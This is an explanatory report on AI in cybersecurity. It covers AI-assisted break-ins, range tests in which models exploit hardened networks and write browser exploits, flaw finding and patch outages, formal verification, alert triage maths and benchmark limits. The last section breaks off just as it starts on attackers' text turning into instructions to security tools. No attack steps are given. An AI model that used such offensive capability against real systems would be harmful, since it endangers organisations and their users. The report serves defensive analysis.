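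There is good evidence that AI speeds up individual steps of a break-in. An agent can read an error message and try again within seconds, at any hour, and the NCSC says a forgotten credential that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. It is less clear how much time AI saves over a complete break-in. The incident reports do not compare similar attacks by people with and without AI, and a human attacker who has already found a working password may need little time to do damage. The range results do show rapid improvement between models, with GPT-6.2 Astra needing little more than a third of its predecessor's median time.

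AI also makes it cheaper to attack many targets, as it does with phishing. At $168 per attempt, an attacker who succeeded against only one company in a hundred would spend about $17,000 on AI for each break-in. That success rate is hypothetical, and the price comes from a test without safeguards, but many attackers could afford far more. In the February case, one person or a small group reached hundreds of devices in under six weeks, partly through ordinary automation. The British and Japanese reports suggest that attacks have increased nationally, but they do not separate the effect of AI from other causes.

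The evidence on how much skill attackers need has changed during 2026. In February, AI helped a low-skilled attacker do more of what was already easy, but the attacker still could not fix a failed exploit or find another approach when the plan stopped working. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did those things themselves. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Lack of skill would matter much less to an attacker who had a model like that without its safeguards. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also expect that in the near term AI will reduce the time, expertise and effort that attacks require. But the cheap open models that the NCSC found in real attacks may be considerably weaker than the ones in the test.

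There is little public evidence so far of anything new in real AI-assisted attacks. The February attacker exploited weak passwords, and the NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness in the autumn's attacks. AI has gone further in tests, where the AI Security Institute saw the two Astra models do what it called "original and experimental security research" for the first time in its ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

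The difference between attacks and tests may partly reflect attackers' limited access to the most capable models, which come with safeguards and monitoring. Attackers also have little reason to look for new methods while weak passwords still work. Capable models are likely to become easier to access. Open models trail the best commercial ones by an estimated four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach a level comparable to the Zero Energy results during 2027.

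## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

The GAO lists finding vulnerabilities in source code among the ways AI helps defenders. Results from 2026 support this, and AI agents can now report flaws faster than people can check them. AI also helps write patches, which change a program to remove a flaw. But a patch protects only those who install it, and installation still depends on staff, working hours and the age of the equipment.

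AI's ability to find software flaws also helps attackers, because they do nearly the same work as defenders. To find a flaw, a model reads the code, predicts where it might fail and runs the program with an input that should trigger the fault. A crash gives a defender evidence to send to the developers, but an attacker can use it to start developing an exploit. Anyone can read open-source code, so both can examine the same material.

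Anthropic tested how well its models could turn known flaws into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive. In several hundred attempts, it turned them into working exploits only twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Those were successful attempts, not separate flaws, and a complete browser has further protections. The next version of Firefox already had fixes for all the flaws, so exploits like these would mainly threaten people who had not updated.

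### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

AI can help with every step of a repair, but not equally.

| Step | What AI speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Find a suspected flaw | Reading code and trying inputs | Getting permission to search private code |
| Confirm it | Writing a test that triggers the fault | Checking reports that lack such a test |
| Judge its severity | Tracing how an outsider could reach the flaw | Learning which systems use the code and what depends on them |
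| Write a patch | Drafting and revising code | Review by the developers |
| Test the patch | Writing and running automatic tests | Trying it with each customer's equipment |
| Release it | Drafting instructions | Coordinating with makers of other affected products |
| Install it everywhere | Listing the affected machines | Approvals, downtime, restarts and failed installations |

A flaw's severity depends on where the software runs. At the water utility in the earlier example, a flaw in the file server is urgent because anyone with the billing clerk's password can reach it, but the same flaw on a disconnected test machine can be fixed later.

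Testing gets slower once a patch leaves its developer. A software company can run thousands of automatic tests in an hour, but it doesn't have a utility's 15-year-old billing program to test against, and that program may rely on the behavior the patch changes. The utility may also have to wait for a night when it can restart the server. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that installing patches is harder to speed up than finding flaws because teams must coordinate and take care to avoid unintended consequences.

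Large companies can hire people for this work. Bank of America took on 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to Forlini (2026) in *'A failure of implementation'*. A local utility can't do that, and *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects among the groups that need money and technical help. The report adds that AI has sped up monitoring and some kinds of repair, but mostly in pilots and controlled settings so far.

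### More reports than people can check

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered programs that searched without human help for flaws planted in open-source software. Together the programs found 54 of these flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted.

Planted flaws are easy to score because the organizers know what they planted. In ordinary software, someone has to check each report. An author at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, had 50 Claude agents at a time look for bugs in LLVM, a set of tools that translate source code into machine code. The agents reported a bug every four minutes in the part for AMD graphics chips and almost two a minute in the part for x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use.

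Even the slower rate is 360 reports a day. If each takes half an hour to check, one person would need more than four working weeks for one day's reports. The author had looked at only about 20 percent of the x86 reports. The bugs the agents found were also less severe on average than those from conventional random testing, in which every bug came with a demonstration that LLVM had produced wrong code.

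False reports also take up time. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file transfer program curl, ended the project's cash rewards for vulnerability reports after a flood of worthless ones, many written with AI. A volunteer may need hours to refute a plausible report that anyone could generate in seconds. Reports are much quicker to check when they include an input that triggers the fault.

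Many real bugs matter little for security. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents write precise mathematical copies of functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, and prove statements about them. The work had covered 16 percent of CPython and produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55, or 13 percent, can crash the program or corrupt its memory. Ordinary Python code can trigger those 55, but an attacker who can already run code on a machine may have easier ways to do harm.

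The British government has used AI to search its own networks for security flaws. Its Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and then expanded to live government systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The word "potential" suggests that staff still had to check the findings.

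### The exposure window

Suppose a developer publishes a patch on day 0. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, and one has a working exploit on day 1. An organization that installs the patch on day 30 is exposed for 29 days. The length of that exposure doesn't depend on how long the developer took to find the flaw.

In general, the number of days of exposure is

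I − X

where I is the day of installation and X is the day on which an exploit first exists, both counted from the patch's release. If I is smaller than X, the organization has patched in time and the exposure is zero.

| Exploit exists | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | Day 30 | 16 |
| Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 |
| Day 1 | Day 7 | 6 |
| 7 days before the patch | Day 30 | 37 |
| 7 days before the patch | Day 0 | 7 |

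If AI cuts the time to write an exploit from 14 days to one, an organization that keeps to its 30-day schedule is exposed for almost twice as long. Finding flaws faster helps in the cases in the last two rows, where attackers know about a flaw before a patch exists. A developer who finds and fixes the flaw first can remove those extra seven days.

Such cases may now be typical of the flaws that attackers use. The journalist Nicole Perlroth wrote in November that the average time to exploit had fallen to minus seven days, according to *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026). On the usual definition, this means that attacks begin, on average, a week before the patch comes out. The average leaves out the many flaws that nobody exploits, and a few very early attacks can lower it considerably. Perlroth also wrote that flaws were being discovered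 at three times last year's pace.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said on November 3 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than 1,000 in the previous month. There are fewer urgent jobs than reported vulnerabilities, because one installation can deliver hundreds of fixes and the Linux developers label almost any bug fix as a possible security fix. But a larger update also changes more things that could break.

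A modest increase in updates can cause long delays. If the water utility can test 20 updates a week and 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a week. After a year it reaches 260 updates, or 13 weeks of work. The utility can put the most dangerous flaws first, but only if it can identify them.

When Horne spoke, experts had not seen exploitation of flaws rise as quickly as discoveries. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC's annual report found that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a patch. In such cases, installing the patch sooner would have helped the victim more than finding flaws faster.

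### Proofs that cover every input

Finding flaws one by one can't show that none are left. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. It used to be too expensive for most software. The landmark proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

On October 22, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs build on. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company, in a few weeks.

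The team began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and check for crashes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different inputs of just 100 bytes. The team therefore turned 239 fuzz tests into mathematical statements that the program being tested will not crash on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote a proof of each statement, and a program called Rocq checked it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

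Claude's mistakes do little harm here because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Nobody needs to read the proofs, which run to about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading the common data format XML.

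The guarantee is strong but narrow.

| The proofs cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong results that do not crash the program |
| The code that the 239 tests run | Other parts of the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time | Programs that run several tasks at once |
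| Programs compiled for RISC-V processors | Versions for other processors |

A library that checks digital signatures could pass this kind of proof and still accept a forged signature, as long as it did not crash.

The choice of processor matters because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Many of the bugs are in the source code, so removing them should help on any processor. But the proofs apply to the compiled machine code, which differs between processor types. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step toward similar proofs for x86. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 proved a security property for complete runs of an x86 program on Linux. A simple program of this kind runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own code as the RISC-V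 version does. The proof also assumes one processor model and allows for the program to crash during startup.

Proofs can cover more than crashes. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs of security properties for the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app, compiled for ARM. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read older messages. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define what "secure" means and how the processor behaves.

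Mistakes in that trusted part are the main remaining danger. If the definition of "secure" leaves something out, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties that have been proved. Keles adds that well-known verified systems have had bugs despite years of expert review, and that AI now produces far more of these proofs than experts can review.

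Verified software also has to reach its users, because a proof about a repaired library doesn't protect a company that still runs last year's version.

### Outages after hurried patches

Within six days in November 2026, Microsoft services failed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide, several large banks had disruptions, and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Officials said there was no coordinated cyberattack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin expressed "98 percent certainty" on this point, according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026).

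The NSA's case has the clearest explanation. Its network for carrying classified messages between employees had problems for three days. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said some systems had not restarted properly after patches to PHP, a programming language that many websites use. On October 21, the NSA and FBI had told organizations to update PHP immediately or take systems offline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*. The NSA's network problems began 27 days later. If the agency was installing the same fixes, it took almost as long as the organization in the 30-day example.

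AI's role in this is less certain. *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It's Finding Too Many Things* (Gil, 2026) summarizes a *Washington Sun* story, based on unnamed sources, which said that NSA officials and bank executives had told members of Congress that the outages came from efforts to fix flaws found by AI. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches, but did not mention Microsoft or the FAA. On the second day of the NSA outage, however, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the PHP flaw.

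Installing a patch quickly can be reasonable even when it causes outages. Suppose, using invented figures, that the water utility faces a 0.1 percent chance each day of a break-in that would cost $5 million. Waiting a week to test a patch then costs $35,000 on average. If the testing lowers the chance of a $1 million outage from 5 percent to 1 percent, it saves $40,000, so testing is slightly better. If AI triples the daily chance of a break-in, waiting costs $105,000, and the utility should install the patch at once and accept more outages. The same reasoning applies to any organization under growing threat.

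Organizations can reduce the risk of patching quickly by updating a few machines first and keeping a way to undo the change. They also need to know which systems each patch affects. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the affected systems.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, expects the surge in patches to peak and then decline as developers fix the underlying problems. That will happen only if developers remove flaws faster than new code adds them. The SemiAnalysis agents showed no sign of running out of bugs when their author stopped them, and CSIS cites experts who warn that more than 10 percent of AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities.

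## Detecting and responding to attacks with AI

Defenders used machine learning to spot intruders long before language models could explain an alert in plain English. In recent experiments, analysts with AI help handled alerts faster and usually more accurately, but none of these studies measured whether organizations suffered fewer break-ins. The main difficulty is that attacks are rare among the millions of harmless events on a network, so even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms. AI saves the most work when it closes alerts before anyone sees them, but this can hide a real attack.

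### From a log entry to a locked account

Suppose the threat actor who stole the billing clerk's password signs in to the water utility's network at 2 a.m. The utility can notice this only if its computers record the login. Servers, laptops and firewalls record events such as logins, downloads and connections in logs, and send copies to a central system.

Detection software searches the logs and raises an alert when an event looks suspicious. Someone then decides whether the alert deserves attention, which is called triage. If it does, an analyst investigates which device the login came from and what else the account did that night. The utility then responds, for example by locking the account and disconnecting the file server. Large organizations give this work to a security operations center, a team that monitors their systems and handles alerts.

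AI suits this work because of the amount of data involved. "The volume is unspeakable," Kevin Walsh, a GAO director and one of the contacts for the AI study, said at a conference covered in GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Revolutionizes Cybersecurity by Doing What Humans Cannot*. The GAO says generative AI also allows scans that account for newly discovered vulnerabilities and current network activity.

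The oldest detection method is a fixed rule, such as one that raises an alert when the same account logs in from two cities too far apart for anyone to have traveled between them in the time between logins. Rules are fast and easy to explain, but they catch only what the people who wrote them expected. The login rule also raises a false alert when the account's owner uses a service that routes internet traffic through another country.

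Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behavior. In 1980, James P. Anderson suggested searching logs for activity at odd hours or unusual amounts of data, according to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). A machine learning system can learn what is normal for each account from past activity. It might flag a clerk's 2 a.m. login because the clerk has always worked days, even if nobody wrote a rule about night logins. But the clerk may be working late, and an intruder who signs in at 10 a.m. and opens a few invoices may not stand out.

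After the alert, a language model can search the logs for related events, summarize what it finds and propose locking the account. It can also use information that no rule covers, such as a note that the clerk is on vacation. But it is too slow to read every event. At one second each, ten million events would take almost four months, so rules and simpler models still select most of the events it reads.

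### Why most alerts are false

A hypothetical organization records 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. A triage filter then keeps 95 percent of the true alerts and 5 percent of the false ones.

| | All events | Alerts from the detector | Alerts left after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
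| Malicious | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Malicious share | 0.001% | about 1% | about 16% |
| Analysts needed, at 10 minutes per alert | – | about 210 | about 12 |

The detector makes few mistakes, but it has 10 million chances to make them. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alert is real is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of events that are malicious, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless events that it flags. When b is tiny, f matters far more than d. Catching all 100 malicious events instead of 99 would barely change the result. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless event in 100,000.

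Axelsson made this argument in 1999, using the example of a small network that logged a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged one harmless record in 1,000, about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to soon learn to ignore them.

The filter makes the workload manageable, but it discards about five true alerts a day. The number of attacks missed as a result depends on how many alerts each attack sets off. If an attack sets off three alerts and the filter classifies each one independently, it will almost never discard all three. But alerts from the same attack tend to look alike, so a filter that misclassifies one may well misclassify the others.

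The mix of real alerts can be even more lopsided than in the example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing center in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The center's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only about one alert in 10,000 involved a successful attack. At least 27 percent came from failed attacks.

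Another 49 percent were benign triggers, alerts that correctly report an event with a legitimate explanation. In a study of 21 practitioners, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that security staff attribute most of their false alarms to such events. A more accurate detector would not eliminate these alerts, because they are already correct about what happened. To dismiss them, staff need to know facts about the organization, such as which employees are traveling.

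The center's network alerts also could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the same period, so raising fewer alerts would not have helped with those four. The center had other detection tools, which the researchers did not study.

False alarms also slow people down. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people, recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists, each judged 50 simulated login alerts. False alarms made up half the alerts for one group and 86 percent for the other. The group with more false alarms took about 40 percent longer. When its members escalated an alert to a senior analyst, they were typically right 33 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent in the other group.

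Arithmetic, rather than carelessness, explains most of that drop in precision. Both groups made the right decision on about three-quarters of the alerts. If the second group had made mistakes at the same rates as the first, about 39 percent of its escalations would have been correct, and its actual average was 42 percent. The extra time is harder to explain by arithmetic.

### Filters that close alerts on their own

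Sophos, the security company that discovered the malware lab, uses a triage filter on its customers' alerts. The filter estimates how likely analysts are to investigate an alert, rather than trying to recognize attacks directly (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025, *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*). It uses how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both at the same customer and elsewhere. If an investigation seems unlikely enough, it closes the alert.

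Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 percent of them. To count its mistakes, Sophos sent human analysts a sample of the alerts the system would have closed. The false-negative rate, meaning the share of alerts worth investigating that the system would close, was 1.36 percent. This was less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week, and in all but two cases the same incident also set off other alerts.

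This filter loses fewer true alerts than the one in the example but leaves analysts with many more false ones. Sophos can move the threshold to close more alerts, but the system would then miss more attacks. The error rate is accurate only if the analysts' decisions are correct. If they routinely dismiss some kind of attack, the system will learn to dismiss it too, and the sample won't reveal the mistake.

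Few filters have been tested this much in real use. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small minority had evidence from working security teams. Most others relied on public test data or simulations, where attacks are often much more common than in real networks and the background activity is tidier.

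Tests of language models have the same weakness. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts from one dataset, but half of those alerts were real attacks. In a second dataset, it classified 34 of 35 alerts correctly, but its one error was missing one of only five attacks. GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer models may do better, but five attacks are too few to show this reliably.

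*SIR-Bench* (2026) is larger, with 794 cases. In its tests, an AI agent for investigating incidents recognized 97.1 percent of the real attacks and correctly rejected 73.4 percent of the false alarms. The paper says typical analysts recognize 85 to 90 percent of attacks and reject 70 to 80 percent of false alarms, but those ranges come from general operational data, not from the same cases. If the agent performed equally well on the 10,000 alerts in the example, it would keep 96 true alerts and about 2,660 false ones, so only 3.5 percent of the remaining alerts would be real.

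Some benchmarks also make the task easier by giving the model the evidence. In SIABench, each alert comes with a selected recording of network traffic, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). That paper introduces a test in which the system starts with a single alert and has to search a live log system for evidence, as an analyst would. This is a better test of the job, because an agent that never finds the log entry revealing a real attack may dismiss the alert.

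### Analysts with and without AI help

Two randomized experiments from 2025 found large benefits from AI help, and both tested a commercial product with its maker's involvement. In one, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), Microsoft tested its own agent for sorting suspicious emails reported by employees. The experiment gave 167 professional analysts 25 emails each and asked which were malicious. One group worked without AI. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious listed first. A third saw the emails in the same order without knowing that AI was involved.

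Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that they review only the emails the agent flags and that the agent never makes a mistake. The agent made no mistakes on the study's 93 emails, but its accuracy was closer to 80 percent in Microsoft's larger internal tests. At 80 percent accuracy, the gain is about fivefold, and it falls to about threefold if a fifth of the reported emails are malicious instead of an eighth.

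Roughly 80 percent of the gain came from emails that analysts no longer had to read, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which halving the time per alert would cut the number of analysts from 210 to 105, while the filter cut it to 12.

Bono concludes that the extra speed did not reduce protection, but the evidence for this is weaker. Analysts and an agent that was 80 percent accurate together caught 70 percent of the malicious emails, compared with 79 percent for analysts working alone. The difference shrank to four points after adjustment for experience and was not statistically significant. But the groups had just over 50 people each, so the trial could have missed a real loss of protection.

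The trial also found that analysts were more likely to miss an attack when the agent's label wrongly called it harmless. Each analyst received one malicious email that the researchers had deliberately labeled harmless, with a plausible but false explanation. Among analysts who saw the label, 46 percent missed the attack, compared with 17 percent of those without AI. Those who saw the label had some reason to trust it, because the researchers had told them that such labels were right 95 percent of the time.

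In the other experiment, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts with or without a product from Dropzone AI. Those with the product were 45 percent faster and 22 percent more accurate on the first alert, and 61 percent faster and 29 percent more accurate on the second. Dropzone supported the project and is a member of the association, which says the company did not influence the content. Because the experiment used only two alerts, both about cloud services, it is hard to know how well the results apply to other investigations.

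For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two researchers worked for 14 months as analysts in a university's security operations center. They spent much of each shift copying values from one system and pasting them into the next. The team built an agent that looks up the outside address in an alert, finds the campus device that contacted it, identifies the owner and drafts a report. The agent can read records but not change anything. The team had no product to sell, but it was evaluating a tool it had built.

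Six analysts used the agent on 108 alerts. The two who used it most typically needed 9.9 and 7.6 minutes per alert. They estimated that an alert took 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes by hand, respectively. A third analyst took 20.6 minutes, longer than their own estimate for a routine alert. The researchers estimated an overall time saving of 30 to 50 percent. This figure is rough because the manual times came from memory and the analysts chose which alerts to give the agent.

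The analysts trusted the agent's evidence more than its conclusions. They reused at least part of its text in 91 percent of cases but reached the same verdict in only 67 percent. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same rule about a tunneling service, which students often set up on their own devices. Recognizing these alerts as benign triggers required local knowledge that the analysts had and the agent lacked. The agent once invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst caught by asking where it had come from.

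In the first four weeks, analysts gave the tool only 1.4 percent of their alerts. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, so that analysts could check a claim at a glance. By the last four weeks the share was 48 percent, although the agent's analysis had not changed. Banstola and colleagues cite a separate study of 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained errors.

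### Faster handling and fewer breaches

Saving five minutes on an alert prevents damage only if the analyst can then respond before the damage occurs. In November 2021, an attacker got into the Illinois supercomputing center through a misconfigured database at 3:42 a.m. and downloaded files to the server two minutes later. Nearly all of the roughly 1,100 alerts came afterward, when the attacker used the server to scan and attack other machines. An analyst who took eight minutes per alert instead of 15 would still have been too late to stop the download, but might have stopped some of the later scans and attacks.

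An automatic response can be fast enough, but false alarms limit where it makes sense. If the organization in the example blocked every event its detector flagged, it would block about 100 harmless events for each malicious one. That may be tolerable when a mistake does little harm. Since 2020, the supercomputing center has automatically blocked some outside addresses that set off alerts. Disconnecting a water utility's control system on the same evidence would be reckless. The GAO offers options for requiring human approval of such steps.

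Other parts of the work are slow for reasons mostly unrelated to reading alerts. The supercomputing center detected about two-thirds of successful attacks on the day they happened, but its investigations took 53 days on average. According to the National Academies, monitoring, checking alerts and coordinating a response are hard to speed up for the same reasons as installing patches.

The best-known figures on actual breaches come from IBM, which sells security products. In its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, organizations that used AI and automation extensively in security had breach costs $1.93 million lower than those that used none. The average breach cost $4.99 million. But organizations that can afford extensive AI may also have more staff and better backups, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

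These figures can't show whether AI prevents breaches, because all 602 organizations surveyed had already had a security incident, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted. Organizations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, six days longer than in the previous year's report, according to ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI, Helping Push the Average Cost of a Data* (2026). Defenders' tools may still have helped, since attacks could have become harder to detect over the same period.

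Measuring directly how well AI prevents breaches would take a much larger experiment than any described here. Suppose 5 percent of organizations have a serious breach each year and AI would lower that to 4 percent. To detect the difference reliably within a year, researchers would need to randomly assign AI tools to about 6,700 organizations and withhold them from as many others.

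## Why AI security tools are hard to trust and test

The GAO calls AI security tools "difficult to test". An experiment with thousands of organizations is unlikely to happen soon, so buyers have to rely on smaller tests. Scores on these tests depend heavily on which cases are chosen, and a tool can answer the same question differently on different days. Attackers may also be able to manipulate a tool because it has to read material they wrote. People and older software have similar weaknesses, so a tool's errors are hard to interpret without comparing them with those of the people or software it would replace.

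### Benchmarks without agreed criteria

The GAO says there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating how well generative AI attacks or defends. The National Academies reached the same conclusion in June 2026 and added that there is no accepted way to track how these abilities change. The two findings may not be independent, because the GAO was reviewing literature for its own study at the time. But existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do measure very different things.

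CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2025, uses 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. SIR-Bench is the set of investigations described earlier. Agent Security Bench collects attacks on AI agents and defenses against them, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

| Benchmark | What it measures | What it leaves out |
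|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Whether an agent can trigger a known flaw, given a description and the source code | Getting into a network and staying there while defenders respond |
| SIR-Bench | Whether an agent can tell real attacks from false alarms | How rare attacks are in a particular network, and what each mistake costs |
| Agent Security Bench | How often attacks on agents succeed, with and without defenses | Attackers who study one product's defenses and adapt to them |

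A high score on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence of a high score on the others. Even a benchmark for the right task can rank products in the wrong order. Suppose the organization from the earlier example is choosing between two triage tools, and its detector still produces 99 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real alerts it keeps | 99% | 90% |
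| Share of false alerts it keeps | 5% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy on a benchmark where half the alerts are real | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy on the organization's own alerts | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Real alerts missed per day | 1 | 10 |
| False alerts left per day | 500 | 50 |

Tool A is more accurate than tool B on the benchmark but less accurate on the organization's own alerts. Accuracy is a poor guide even on those alerts, because a tool that dismissed all of them would score 99.0 percent and catch nothing. Tool A leaves analysts 450 more false alerts a day than tool B. If each takes $10 of an analyst's time, the organization pays $4,500 a day to catch nine more real alerts, or $500 for each. Whether that is a good price depends on the damage a missed alert leads to, which differs between organizations and which accuracy does not measure.

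A model's performance also depends on the tools it can use and how freely it can act. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers combine them with tools and let them act on their own. Booz Allen sells security services to the government, but the argument is sound and also applies to defense. A model that can search a company's logs may do far better than the same model with only the text of an alert, so a model's benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a product built on it will work.

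The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress have the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed, develop a standard set of tests based on real-world tasks. Shared tests would make scores easier to compare, but developers could tune their models to a public test, and any test can quickly become outdated. TechInformed's headline was reasonable earlier in 2026, but by December two models, working without human help, had repeatedly taken over a hardened test network that no defenders were watching.

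### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "This login looks", the model might give "suspicious" a 70 percent chance and "routine" 30 percent. The model bases each new token on the text so far, including the word just picked, so a single early difference can lead to the opposite verdict.

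Operators can set a model to always pick the most probable token, but the output may still vary. Because computers round numbers, a sum can depend on the order of addition. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server that processes many customers' requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. If two tokens are almost tied, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

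In 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to an open model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. When the lab fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Generative AI is therefore nondeterministic partly because of how companies choose to run it.

A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still be unreliable. It may give the same wrong verdict every time, or change its verdict when the alert contains a different username. According to the National Academies, even expert users may be unable to fully predict or explain what a generative system does in some situations.

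Testers therefore need many runs. If a tool misjudges a certain alert 5 percent of the time, it has about a 60 percent chance of getting all of ten runs right. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without an error. Those runs also have to use alerts like the ones the tool will handle in practice, because repeating one alert 3,000 times doesn't test the tool on any others. If the vendor updates the model, the old results may no longer apply.

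Errors also accumulate when an agent works in steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 82 percent of the time, if the errors are independent. The agent may correct some mistakes, but it may also build on an early one, for example by misreading an address and then disconnecting the wrong server.

An auditor can find out why a fixed rule locked an account by running the rule again on the same login, but a language model may give a different answer the second time. The auditor therefore needs a record made at the time of the decision, including the exact input, the model's version and settings, and every action it took. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute because it can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached the decision.

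Many organizations' procedures do not yet allow for this. Participants in a federal roundtable, summarized in ATARC's *Adopting an AI-Enhanced Risk-Based Approach for Cybersecurity Efficiency* (2026), said that existing approaches assume static systems, predictable behavior and decisions traceable to a person. The security company Qualys was a partner in the event.

### How a log entry can become an instruction

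Security tools have to read text that attackers write. A phishing filter has to read suspicious emails to work, and logs often contain text from outsiders, such as what a visitor typed into a login form.

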